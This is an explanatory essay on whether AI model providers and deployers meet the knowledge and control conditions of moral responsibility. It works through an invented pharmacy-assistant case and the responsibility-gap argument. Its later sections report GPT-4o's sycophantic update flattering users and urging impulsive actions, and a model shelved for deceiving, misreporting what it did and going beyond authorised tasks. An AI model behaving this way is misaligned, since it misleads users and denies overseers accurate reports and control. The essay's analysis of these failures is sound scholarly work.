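# Knowledge and control as conditions of responsibility for foundation-model providers and deployers

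## The two conditions of moral responsibility and the parties in the supply chain

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which many organisations build different products. The provider is the organisation that trains and releases the model. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into a product or service and offers it to people. When such a product harms somebody, both the provider and the deployer have had a part in it. The provider can plead that it did not know how the product's customers would use the model, and the deployer can plead that it did not make the model and cannot look inside it.

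Whether a plea like that excuses anybody depends on what moral responsibility requires. Philosophers usually give two conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a standard statement of them. To be responsible for an act, a person must have had enough control over it (the control condition, or freedom condition) and must have been aware of the right things when they acted (the epistemic condition, from the Greek word for knowledge). Each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient, so somebody who meets only one is not responsible, or at least not directly.

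### Responsibility, blame and liability

Moral responsibility, in the sense used here, is a relation between a person and something they have already done or brought about, and it makes it proper to hold them accountable for that thing. In everyday speech the term often means a duty instead, as when someone says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. "Responsible" can also mean only "the cause of". Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but if they had no reason to expect an explosion, it is doubtful that they are to blame.

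Someone is blameworthy for a wrong when it is fitting to blame them for it, which many philosophers since P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) have taken to mean that it is fitting to resent them. Someone is answerable for what they did when others can properly ask them to explain and justify it, whether or not they are blameworthy. Someone is legally liable when a jurisdiction's law exposes them to a penalty or an order to pay compensation.

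These can come apart. A surgeon who takes off a leg to save a life is answerable for it, has a good answer, and is not to blame. Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, builds her whole account on answerability: a person is responsible for something when it would be intelligible to ask them for their justifying reasons. The reasons need not be good ones. To answer for an act, on the definition in *Answerability Without Answers* (2014), is to offer reasons that are at least meant to justify it. Kiener, in *Strict Moral Answerability*, goes further and counts as answerable even a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. (The word is not settled. David Shoemaker, for one, reserves it for the responsibility people bear for their evaluative judgments.)

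Legal questions about responsibility are often close to the philosophical ones. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that legal responsibility for a human agent's actions or a machine's failure is not absolute, but depends on which risks one could foresee and which precautions one took against them. But a court can hold a company liable even when nobody has reason to resent it, and much blameworthy conduct is legal.

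### The control condition

One natural reading of "control" is that the agent could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published an example meant to show that responsibility does not require this. Jones is considering an action. Black wants him to do it and can interfere with his deliberation to make sure that he does. Jones decides to do it without any interference from Black. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own.

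Critics have asked how Black could be certain what Jones would choose. If some sign guarantees the choice, then it has causes that fix it in advance, and those who think such causes rule out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones may have had an alternative after all. Frankfurt's defenders have answered with more elaborate versions of the story, but the dispute continues.

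The philosopher John Martin Fischer agrees with Frankfurt, and argues that responsibility requires only guidance control, not regulative control. An agent with regulative control has real access to alternatives. An agent with guidance control steers their own behaviour as free agents do, whether or not they could have done otherwise. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, describes this as controlling one's behaviour without having control over it. For example, a learner driver who turns left guides the turn, even if the instructor would otherwise have forced the wheel left.

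Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the most influential account of its kind. An agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, ordinarily a person's practical reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism rather than the whole agent because of cases like Jones's. With Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, but his own reasoning, without interference, might well have responded to a reason against it.

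In this definition, responsiveness to reasons rules out the person under hypnosis, whose behaviour no reason would have changed. Ownership concerns how the agent came by the mechanism, and is meant to exclude, among others, people whose motives are the product of brainwashing. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006) describes ownership as developing gradually through moral education. A person comes to believe that their choices make a difference to the world, and that they are a fair target for praise and blame because of those choices. By taking responsibility in this way, they make the mechanism their own.

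Fischer and Ravizza first required only weak responsiveness to reasons, but moved to moderate responsiveness in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (online edition 2012), a chapter of the 1998 book. A moderately responsive mechanism may miss some good reasons, but the reasons it does register must form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones. For example, a pharmacist who would stop selling a tablet after one death but not after ten shows no such pattern.

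Some critics of the account focus on the gap between recognising a reason and acting on it. Others, including Smith, deny that people must control a thing to be responsible for it, and hold that it need only reflect their judgments about what matters. The account is also harder to apply to providers and deployers because they are companies. Fischer and Ravizza wrote about persons with minds, and showing that a company has a mechanism of its own takes a further argument.

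Guidance control of an act is not enough to make an agent responsible for the act's consequences. Carolina Sartorio proposes, in a 2016 book quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and the relevant epistemic conditions hold. This principle matters when harm occurs later and through other people's actions. A company that released a model last year does not control the conversation in which that model misleads someone today. Under Sartorio's principle, it can still be responsible for the harm if it is responsible for the release, the release is a cause of the harm, and it was aware of the relevant facts. In such cases, responsibility depends heavily on the epistemic condition.

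### The epistemic condition

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. There was no good reason to press it, such as saving her from a bullet. If we assume that John acted entirely freely, the remaining question is what he must have been aware of to be blameworthy. The literature has four candidate answers.

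To be morally responsible, John must be aware of the act. If he takes the button for a light switch, he does not know that he is starting a treadmill. If he knows what the button does but has not noticed Mary, he does not know that he is starting a treadmill with someone on it. In both cases he knows that he is pressing a button, but he is not aware of the act under the description that matters, so he seems to have an excuse.

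John must be aware of the act's moral significance. Some philosophers hold that this requires him to believe that what he is doing is wrong. Others think he need only believe that it will hurt Mary, since that is what makes it wrong. On this weaker requirement, someone with bad values who knows he is hurting another person is not excused by thinking there is nothing wrong with it.

John must be aware of the consequences, in this case the broken arm. Authors usually require only reasonable foreseeability, meaning that John could and should have foreseen the consequences, even if he did not. They disagree about whether he must have expected a broken arm specifically or only that somebody might get hurt.

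Finally, he must be aware of alternatives. Neil Levy holds that people may not need real alternatives to be blameworthy, but must believe they had some, such as leaving the button alone. Sartorio disagrees, holding that someone who knows they have no alternative can still be blameworthy, as long as that knowledge plays no part in their decision to do wrong.

Most philosophers add that ignorance does not excuse, or only partly excuses, a person who is to blame for being ignorant (culpable ignorance). John might be to blame for his ignorance if he had ignored a sign over the button reading "Caution: activates treadmill".

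"Knowledge" is in one respect too strong a word for this condition. Gideon Rosen imagines a man named Dorfman who buys arsenic to poison his wife. The chemist is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman has no good reason to believe him. But this time the chemist sells him real arsenic, and Dorfman's wife dies. Dorfman's evidence was too poor for him to know that he was giving her poison, yet he is just as blameworthy as if he had known. Many philosophers conclude that true belief is enough to meet this condition. If they are right, a company that correctly believed its product was dangerous cannot excuse itself by showing that its evidence was weak.

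Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief has to be conscious at the moment of acting. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think it does. Their opponents give the example of a babysitter who knows about a child's allergy but forgets it and serves the wrong food. Most people would still blame the babysitter. Requiring conscious belief would also let people avoid blame by deliberately not thinking about what they are doing.

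Philosophers disagree about how separate the two conditions are. On one family of views, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* covers at length, awareness is partly a matter of control, because people who do not realise that an act is wrong cannot avoid it on the grounds that it is wrong. A party that lacks the relevant awareness may then fail both conditions at once. On other views the conditions are independent, and a party can fully control an act without understanding it.

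The conditions also don't have to hold when the harm occurs. A person too drunk to control or notice what he is doing can be responsible for it, because he was in control and aware when he chose to drink. Philosophers call this derivative responsibility, as opposed to direct responsibility, where the agent meets every condition at the time of the act.

### From the provider to the person affected

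John's case has one agent, one button and one victim in the same room, but more parties are involved when a product built on a foundation model harms someone. Reed and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London, whose research Microsoft paid for, describe a chain with four positions. The developer creates and trains the model. The deployer adapts it to a particular use, and there may be several deployers working one after another or side by side, like parts suppliers in manufacturing. The user, who may be a private person or a firm such as a bank, gives the finished system its requests. The recipient, at the end of the chain, is affected by what the system does but had no part in producing it.

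Authors use different names for these parties. Reed and colleagues use "developer" for the party more often called the "provider", which is also the term in the EU's AI Act. The Act uses "deployer" for the party that puts a system to use, whom Reed and colleagues call the user. They reserve "deployer" for the organisation between the developer and the user, which turns a general model into a specific product.

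Each party in the supply chain knows different things. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and how they tend to fail, but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Users know best what they want the system for, but may not know about failures that someone further up the chain has already found. Some risks are not visible to any party, because they arise only when one party's technology interacts with another's.

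How separate the provider and deployer are depends on how the provider releases the model, which it can do in three main ways. One is to offer the model inside its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The company that made the model then also runs the service, so it is both provider and deployer.

A provider can sell access to its model through a paid interface. The deployer's software sends each request to computers that hold the model and receives the reply. The deployer writes the standing instructions and builds everything around the model, but does not get the weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. The provider keeps control of the weights and keeps the power to change the model or cut off a customer.

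The provider can instead publish the weights, making the model open-weight. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training for a narrower purpose. The provider usually does not see what happens to these copies and cannot recall them.

The excuses "we did not know the use" and "we could not change the model" are most plausible when the model is offered through a paid interface. A company that deploys its own model can make neither very convincingly, and a deployer with the skill and money can change an open-weight model.

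### The pharmacy case

The following example and its figures are invented. A pharmacy chain builds a medicines assistant on another company's model, which it accesses through a paid interface. The assistant answers questions that patients type in about their medicines. The model company is the provider and the pharmacy chain is the deployer. The user is usually the patient, who is also the person affected, but a daughter might ask on behalf of her father.

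A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The model has a disposition to give in sometimes when a user insists on something false about a medicine. The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a year. In 2% of them, a patient who has missed a dose insists that it is safe to double the next one, which is false for the medicines in question. The model corrects most of these patients but wrongly agrees with 3%.

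100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 risky questions a year

2,000 × 0.03 = 60 dangerous answers a year

The provider knows the 3% rate because, before release, it tested the model on simulated patients who kept pressing after it refused, and counted how often it gave way. It does not know that one of its customers receives 2,000 such questions a year. Without knowing how many its customers receive in total, it cannot calculate the yearly number of dangerous answers, which would be zero if its customers all write advertising copy, three if a hundred patients ask, and 3,000 if a hundred thousand do.

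The pharmacy knows about the 2,000 questions because its software sorts incoming questions by topic. Nobody there has checked the answers, and nobody has told the pharmacy about the 3%. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason this kind of knowledge isn't shared. As far as the pharmacy knows, anywhere from zero to 2,000 of the answers could be dangerous. Neither company can calculate that 60 are dangerous without the other's figure.

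The calculation assumes that real patients sway the model as often as the fictional ones did. It also counts answers rather than injuries. Some patients will ask a pharmacist before acting on the answer, and some will take the double dose without lasting harm. Someone who knew both figures would know only to expect roughly 60 such answers in the coming year, not which patients would receive them.

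## The argument that no single party meets both conditions

In the pharmacy case, the model company knows how often its model gives in to an insistent patient, and the pharmacy knows how many patients insist. One argument starts from splits of this kind and concludes that nobody is responsible for the harm:

1. A party is responsible for a harm only if it had both knowledge and control, at the same time and with regard to that same harm.
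2. The provider has control without knowledge.
3. The deployer has knowledge without control.
4. No other party has both.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

The conclusion follows, provided that "knowledge" and "control" mean the same thing in every line. It depends on only half of premise 2, that the provider lacks knowledge, and half of premise 3, that the deployer lacks control, since lacking either condition is enough to rule a party out. The other halves, that the provider has control and the deployer has knowledge, explain why the result seems wrong rather than merely unlucky, because the two companies together had everything that responsibility requires.

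### From learning machines to supply chains

The argument has its roots in Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn but starts with machines that don't. If a non-learning machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what happens, but if it has a construction flaw, the manufacturer is. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling her what the machine will do, so that she can handle it predictably. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

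Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower adjust their own program to the traffic in the building. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that it could neither predict nor prevent the delay because the program had changed since delivery. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do, and calls this the responsibility gap.

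Matthias already discusses two parties, the manufacturer and the operator, but in his account knowledge and control go together. The operator gets both from the manual, and nobody has either when the machine keeps learning. In the newer argument, the provider has one and the deployer has the other.

The cause also differs from the one Matthias mainly emphasizes, which is that some machines learn while in use, so tests before delivery reveal little about how they will behave months later. The pharmacy's model does not learn from its patients. Its weights stay the same until the provider changes them, so the provider can test the same model that patients are using. The provider lacks information about the pharmacy's customers, which the pharmacy could send by email.

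One reason such emails are rare, according to an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is modularity, the practice of building systems from standard components so that nobody has to understand the inside of every one. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also makes it harder to find out whether a component's training data was biased, or what a customer will do with the component. People then disclaim responsibility for such questions. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, write that earlier work treated algorithmic systems as the product of "many hands", and that those hands increasingly belong to separate organisations connected by flows of data.

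AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight, may be widening the split. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents increase the differences in what each party knows. They doubt that making providers disclose more would solve the problem of fragmented responsibility.

Reed and colleagues (July 2026) come closest to the full argument. They say that no actor in the chain has "a complete picture" of how the system works, that developers and deployers each work without knowing what the other has done, and that neither has knowledge and control at the same time. A failure can also result from several choices that were each reasonable, and in that case they think no party is fully morally responsible.

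They still describe moral responsibility as distributed along the chain rather than absent, and want regulators to consider each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded their research. It sells cloud computing and AI services, so it has an interest in where responsibility falls, although a proposal to bring suppliers under regulation doesn't obviously serve that interest.

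Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) for the claim that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. This claim is identical or nearly identical to premise 1.

Yet Fraser and Suzor argue that fault remains in the supply chain, and that it is easier to find by examining the conditions that made the harm likely than by looking for a single wrong output with a technical cause. These conditions are what the system lets people do, where they use it, and how the organisations around it work. Fraser and Suzor then ask which of them each party could reasonably have foreseen. So one can accept premise 1 and still reject the conclusion. Whether one does depends largely on how one describes the harm.

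### Control over what, and knowledge of what

Suppose the harm is defined as a single event, in which one patient reads one wrong answer and takes a double dose. Neither the provider nor anyone at the pharmacy foresaw or steered that conversation. Premise 2 is then mistaken in granting the provider control, but the conclusion still follows, since nobody meets either condition. However, defining the harm this narrowly makes premise 1 far too strict. Someone who poisons a bottle on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it and has no control over who drinks it, but nobody would accept that as an excuse for the death.

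Suppose instead that "the harm" means a kind of harm, namely patients taking dangerous doses on the assistant's advice. The provider now has some control, because its training shaped the model's disposition to give in. But the claim that the provider has no knowledge is much harder to maintain, since it measured that disposition at 3%. Premise 2 looks plausible only if "the harm" means the kind of harm when we consider control and the particular harm when we consider knowledge. Premise 1 is about control over and knowledge of the same harm, so the argument fails.

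There is a similar slide in premise 3. The pharmacy's knowledge is knowledge of the use, not of the danger.

| | How often the model gives in (3%) | How many patients insist (2,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the rate and can try to lower it by further training | Does not know the number, and can change it only by cutting the pharmacy off |
| Pharmacy | Does not know the rate and cannot retrain the model | Knows the number and can lower it by passing such questions to a pharmacist |

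In this description, each company has some knowledge of and some control over one of two numbers. The expected number of dangerous answers is the product of the two, so a company that halves its own number halves the expected number of dangerous answers, even if it never learns the other number.

A defender of the argument could reply that the 3% is only a statistic. Matthias says this about his elevators. It may be true that 97% of them operate within 1% of their best performance, but that is no guarantee against errors, so he thinks the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible. This seems hasty, because the owner of a lorry whose brakes fail on three descents in a hundred cannot excuse a crash by saying that he didn't know which descents they would be.

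Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning in the manual, though he calls this "a different point". In the pharmacy case, the missing warning is nearly the whole complaint, because the provider knew that its model gave in under pressure and sold access to it without telling the customer.

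A party must have both knowledge and control at the same time, during some act of its own, but that act can come well before the harm. This is because responsibility can be derivative, as it is for the person who chose to get drunk. For a provider, the act might be releasing the model, or continuing to sell access to it after receiving complaints.

The provider of an open-weight model may never have knowledge and control at the same time. Before publication, it can still hold the model back but does not know who will use it. If it learns of a dangerous use a year later, it can no longer recall the copies. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) supports open weights but accepts that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. The provider's responsibility then depends on what it knew, or should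 have known, on the day of release.

### Complete and partial control

A party can know enough to be responsible without having a complete picture. A surgeon, for example, lacks a complete picture because they rely on a laboratory, an anaesthetist and the makers of a dozen instruments. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) write in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that no actor has complete control or a complete overview of complex technologies, but many have some control or influence, and therefore have responsibilities based on fault, prevention or the benefit they draw. They think an apparent liability gap can become an overlap, with several parties responsible at once. Their subject is tort and contract law, but incomplete knowledge or control does not rule out moral responsibility either.

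Even Matthias treats control as a matter of degree. He writes that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility", and his gap arises when nobody has *enough* control. Porter, in a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, likewise describes the gap argument as the claim that humans do not *sufficiently* meet the control and knowledge conditions. This version of the argument is better but harder to defend, because its defenders must say how much knowledge and control are enough, then show that the provider falls short on one and the deployer on the other. If they set very high thresholds, the surgeon will not meet them either.

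Reed and colleagues remark that none of the parties is fully responsible. If responsibility comes in degrees, each of them could still be partly responsible. And if both companies are partly responsible, the conclusion that nobody is responsible is false, although their combined responsibility might be less than the harm seems to call for.

### Knowledge as a part of control

Premise 2 assumes that a party can have control without knowledge. The usual view in philosophy is that the two conditions are distinct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, which cite Fischer and Ravizza as an example. But Alfred Mele, Neil Levy, and Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless hold that knowledge is part of control, and Matthias seems to agree. He says an agent needs control "in a suitable sense", a phrase he borrows from Fischer and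 Ravizza, and explains this control as knowing the particular facts around one's action and being able to choose freely based on them.

A locked safe shows why someone might hold this view. A man who doesn't know the combination is physically able to dial the right numbers, but he could open the safe only by luck, and it would be odd to say that he controls whether it opens. Levy argues similarly that people who do wrong without realising it might have done the right thing by chance, but could not have reasoned their way to it, so they were not free in the way that blame requires. Randolph Clarke disagrees. He thinks that a person is blameworthy if they should and could have known better and were able to act rightly.

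On Levy's view, a provider that knows nothing about a use has no control over the resulting harm, so premise 2 is false as it stands. The conclusion still follows, because it depends only on what each party lacks, but the argument becomes more like Matthias's, in which nobody has control. On this view, if the pharmacy told the provider about its 2,000 questions, it would give the provider some control over the harm as well as knowledge of it.

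Levy's work is awkward support for the claim that AI creates a special gap, though. His 2011 book concludes that even people who knowingly act against their own better judgment are not blameworthy. If he is right, the pharmacy and the provider are in the same position as everyone else. The narrower claim, that knowledge is a part of control, does not by itself imply his conclusion. Some philosophers, including Gunnar Björnsson and Holly Smith, deny that responsibility has a distinct epistemic condition at all. If they are right, premise 1 needs rewriting.

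### Users, cloud hosts and the model itself

Premise 4 is false whenever a user deliberately misuses a system. Someone who has an assistant write letters to defraud pensioners knows what the letters are for and chooses to send them. Buytaert, who founded the web software project Drupal, compares this with a fraudulent website built on Drupal's freely available code, where the site's owner is responsible for the fraud and the project is not responsible merely because he used its code. Other parties may sometimes share the blame. Buytaert also mentions bars, which in many American states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who goes on to hurt someone.

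*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill user who told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen and got the reply "That's very wise". He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in royal grounds. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the liability of the company behind it. Chail knew what he was planning, but his mental illness makes it less clear how far he met the control condition than in the fraudster's case.

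The argument therefore applies mainly to harms that nobody intended. Krook describes a user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal, which the agent then pursues by committing a crime. Neither the developer nor the user could have predicted this. By contrast, he proposes offences based on intent for users who knowingly bypass a system's safeguards. The patient in the pharmacy case also intends no harm. She decides whether to swallow the tablets, but she does not know that the answer she received is false.

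Organisations that use AI have less claim to innocence. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, reasoning that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility under the regulations. This legal finding concerns one public body and a system that was not a foundation model, but the tax authority's defence was much the same as the one in the argument discussed here.

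Cloud hosts, the companies whose computers run the model or the product, have crude control because they can switch the machines off. They ordinarily do not know how the model behaves under pressure or what the pharmacy's patients ask, so premise 4 usually holds for them, though a complaint can change that. Reed and colleagues explain that European and British rules for online platforms tie a host's liability largely to whether it knew that content was illegal and how it responded to notice. A cloud host that has learned of a dangerous product is in a comparable position. Many large cloud companies also sell ready-made AI models, which makes them providers or distributors as well.

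The model itself is the remaining candidate. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility for a chatbot's false statement seems to belong to the chatbot rather than to its owner. He admits that this would mean broadening the concept of responsibility, and that the alternative is to deny that chatbots really make statements. So premise 4 holds under the present concept of responsibility. Krook finds the idea of holding AI agents criminally responsible unsatisfying on practical grounds.

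Finally, the argument does not cover a company that deploys its own model, because premises 2 and 3 would contradict each other about it.

### Which premise each reply denies

Custers and colleagues in effect deny premise 1, because they think partial control can be enough. Those who defend weaker kinds of responsibility, such as answerability, can accept premise 1 for blame but deny it for these weaker kinds. They would then accept the conclusion only as a claim that nobody is to blame.

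Lawyers have replied most often to premise 2. In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser grants that nobody directly foresees or controls an AI system's outputs as a car manufacturer controls an airbag. But he thinks dangerous arrangements are foreseeable and often under human control, such as companies marketing companion chatbots to people with mental illness and making them available to children. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape responsibility merely because the particular chain of events was novel or obscure. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, adds that what anyone can foresee depends largely on how diligently the system's creators have investigated it, and that they currently have little incentive to do so. If so, a provider may have partly caused its own ignorance.

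Buytaert rejects premise 3. The company that builds a product decides which data and tools the system can access and which actions need a person's approval, all without changing the weights. One could also reject premise 4 on the grounds that the provider and the deployer can together form a group that knows and controls enough.

Some critics accept that nobody is responsible but deny that this leaves a gap. Löhr cites Daniel Tigard and Sebastian Köhler among those who suspect that the standard examples are just accidents. Matthias takes the same view of a case in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. He holds that nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, because the technician could do nothing about the sandstorm or the delay. Whether the pharmacy's 60 dangerous answers are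 an accident of that sort depends on what the two companies could have found out and changed.

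## What providers control: training, release and continued access

A provider uses training to shape how a model tends to behave, and it decides whether and how to release the model. After release, it can monitor use, filter replies, update the model or cut off customers. How much control it has at each stage depends on whether it offers the model in its own product, sells access through an API, or publishes the weights.

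| | Hosted product | Paid interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Can train a replacement and swap it in | Can train a replacement, but the deployer's instructions also affect replies | Can train a new version, which reaches only those who install it |
| Release | Can start with a few users and reverse the decision | Can choose its customers and set terms | Can decide once, and cannot take the model back |
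| After release | Can monitor, filter, rewrite the standing instructions and restore an old version | Can monitor, filter, update and suspend customers, but cannot rewrite their products | Can publish warnings and corrected versions |

### Training changes probabilities

A language model writes a reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

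P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Every term also depends on the conversation so far. Training changes the weights, which determine these probabilities. A provider can therefore make a kind of reply more or less common, but nobody at the company picks the reply a particular patient gets.

OpenAI describes one common training method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of an update that went wrong. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and rates them with a set of reward signals. It then adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for the model's behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The choice of signals and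 the weight given to each shape the model's final behaviour.

An invented calculation shows how this can produce a disposition that nobody wanted. A patient insists on something false, and the model can either correct her or agree. A signal for accuracy gives the correction 1.0 and the agreement 0.2. A signal for user approval gives the correction 0.3 and the agreement 0.9. If accuracy counts for 60% of the rating and approval for 40%, the correction wins:

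correction: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

agreement: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

If the company swaps the two shares, agreement wins:

correction: 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

agreement: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62

The company never told the model to agree with false claims. It only let approval count for more.

A provider can also rarely bring a probability down to zero. Suppose it cut the pharmacy model's 3% to one in ten thousand. The expected number of dangerous answers would fall from 60 a year to 0.2. With 2,000 risky questions a year, and treating each one as independent of the others, the chance of at least one dangerous answer would still be

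1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 18%

So the provider could remove nearly all the danger and still be unable to promise that no patient will get such an answer.

Before release, providers have the same power to train the model in all three release modes. After release, a provider that runs the model on its own computers can replace it, but published copies stay the same until their owners replace or fine-tune them. With the paid interface, each reply depends on the weights and on standing instructions that the deployer writes. The provider shapes how the model tends to respond to instructions of a certain kind.

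### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the update was meant to make the model more intuitive and helpful. Instead, the model became sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

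The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI had already said in its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

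OpenAI checks an update in several ways before launch. Automated tests measure abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Expert staff talk to the model. Safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly cover direct harm by malicious users, though the company also tests answers to questions about health and suicide. Finally, the company gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and examines their ratings, preferences and usage.

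The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. No test before launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call". User approval was both a training signal for the update and the evidence that decided the launch, so the A/B test was a poor check on it.

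The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see from usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI reversed the update before it was sure what had caused the problem. In its account of 2 May, it still said only that the individual changes "may have played a part". A company that keeps a model's old weights can remove a disposition by restoring them, even if it doesn't know what caused it.

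This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in making the fault look subtle and the repair quick. But OpenAI also admits to the missing test and to overriding its testers, which it had no obvious reason to invent. The speed of the repair depended a good deal on how OpenAI had released the model. In ChatGPT, OpenAI ran the model, wrote the standing instructions and received the complaints. If the same fault had appeared in a customer's product, OpenAI could still have restored the old model, but it could not have rewritten the customer's instructions.

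### Whether influence over training amounts to control

One could accept all this and still deny that providers control what their models do. OpenAI tried to make a model more helpful and made it sycophantic. If training can miss its target by that much, it looks more like breeding dogs than building cars. A breeder influences the temperament of a litter, but it would be odd to say that she controls whether a particular puppy bites.

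Reed and colleagues raise a version of this worry about AI agents. The user sets the agent's goal, but the agent works out how to reach it, which they call solution autonomy. Its behaviour can also drift as its interactions accumulate. They think this unpredictability makes control harder, perhaps impossible, and so breaks the causal link people use to attribute a harm to a specific human. They cite Montagnani, Najjar and Davola, who call the result an "accountability gap".

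The objection seems right about single replies but much less convincing about how often the model gives them, because training does change that frequency. Nor does it help much to say that the effect was unintended. OpenAI changed how its model behaved throughout ChatGPT in two days, which is a great deal of influence, but it did not know how the behavior was changing. If knowledge and control are separate conditions, that failure belongs under the epistemic condition. On Levy's view, knowledge is part of control, so the failure would also reduce OpenAI's control.

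A better version of the objection is that providers cannot change one of a model's dispositions without unintentionally changing others. Such unintended changes occurred when OpenAI gave user feedback more weight, and again in a model that the company never released.

### The decision to release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

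Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also improved by showing less "model laziness", the tendency to stop short when a task becomes difficult. But a model that persists through obstacles may also exceed the limits its user has set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the right balance was hard to find. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression while continuing to refine the model.

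OpenAI had not managed to train the combination of dispositions it wanted and did not yet know why, but it could still decline to release the result, and it did. This suggests a reply to the objection about weak influence. Guidance control concerns an agent's own conduct, and a model's answer to a stranger is not the provider's conduct in any ordinary sense. Releasing the model is the provider's conduct, and any randomness in the model's replies does not extend to the decision to offer it to the public.

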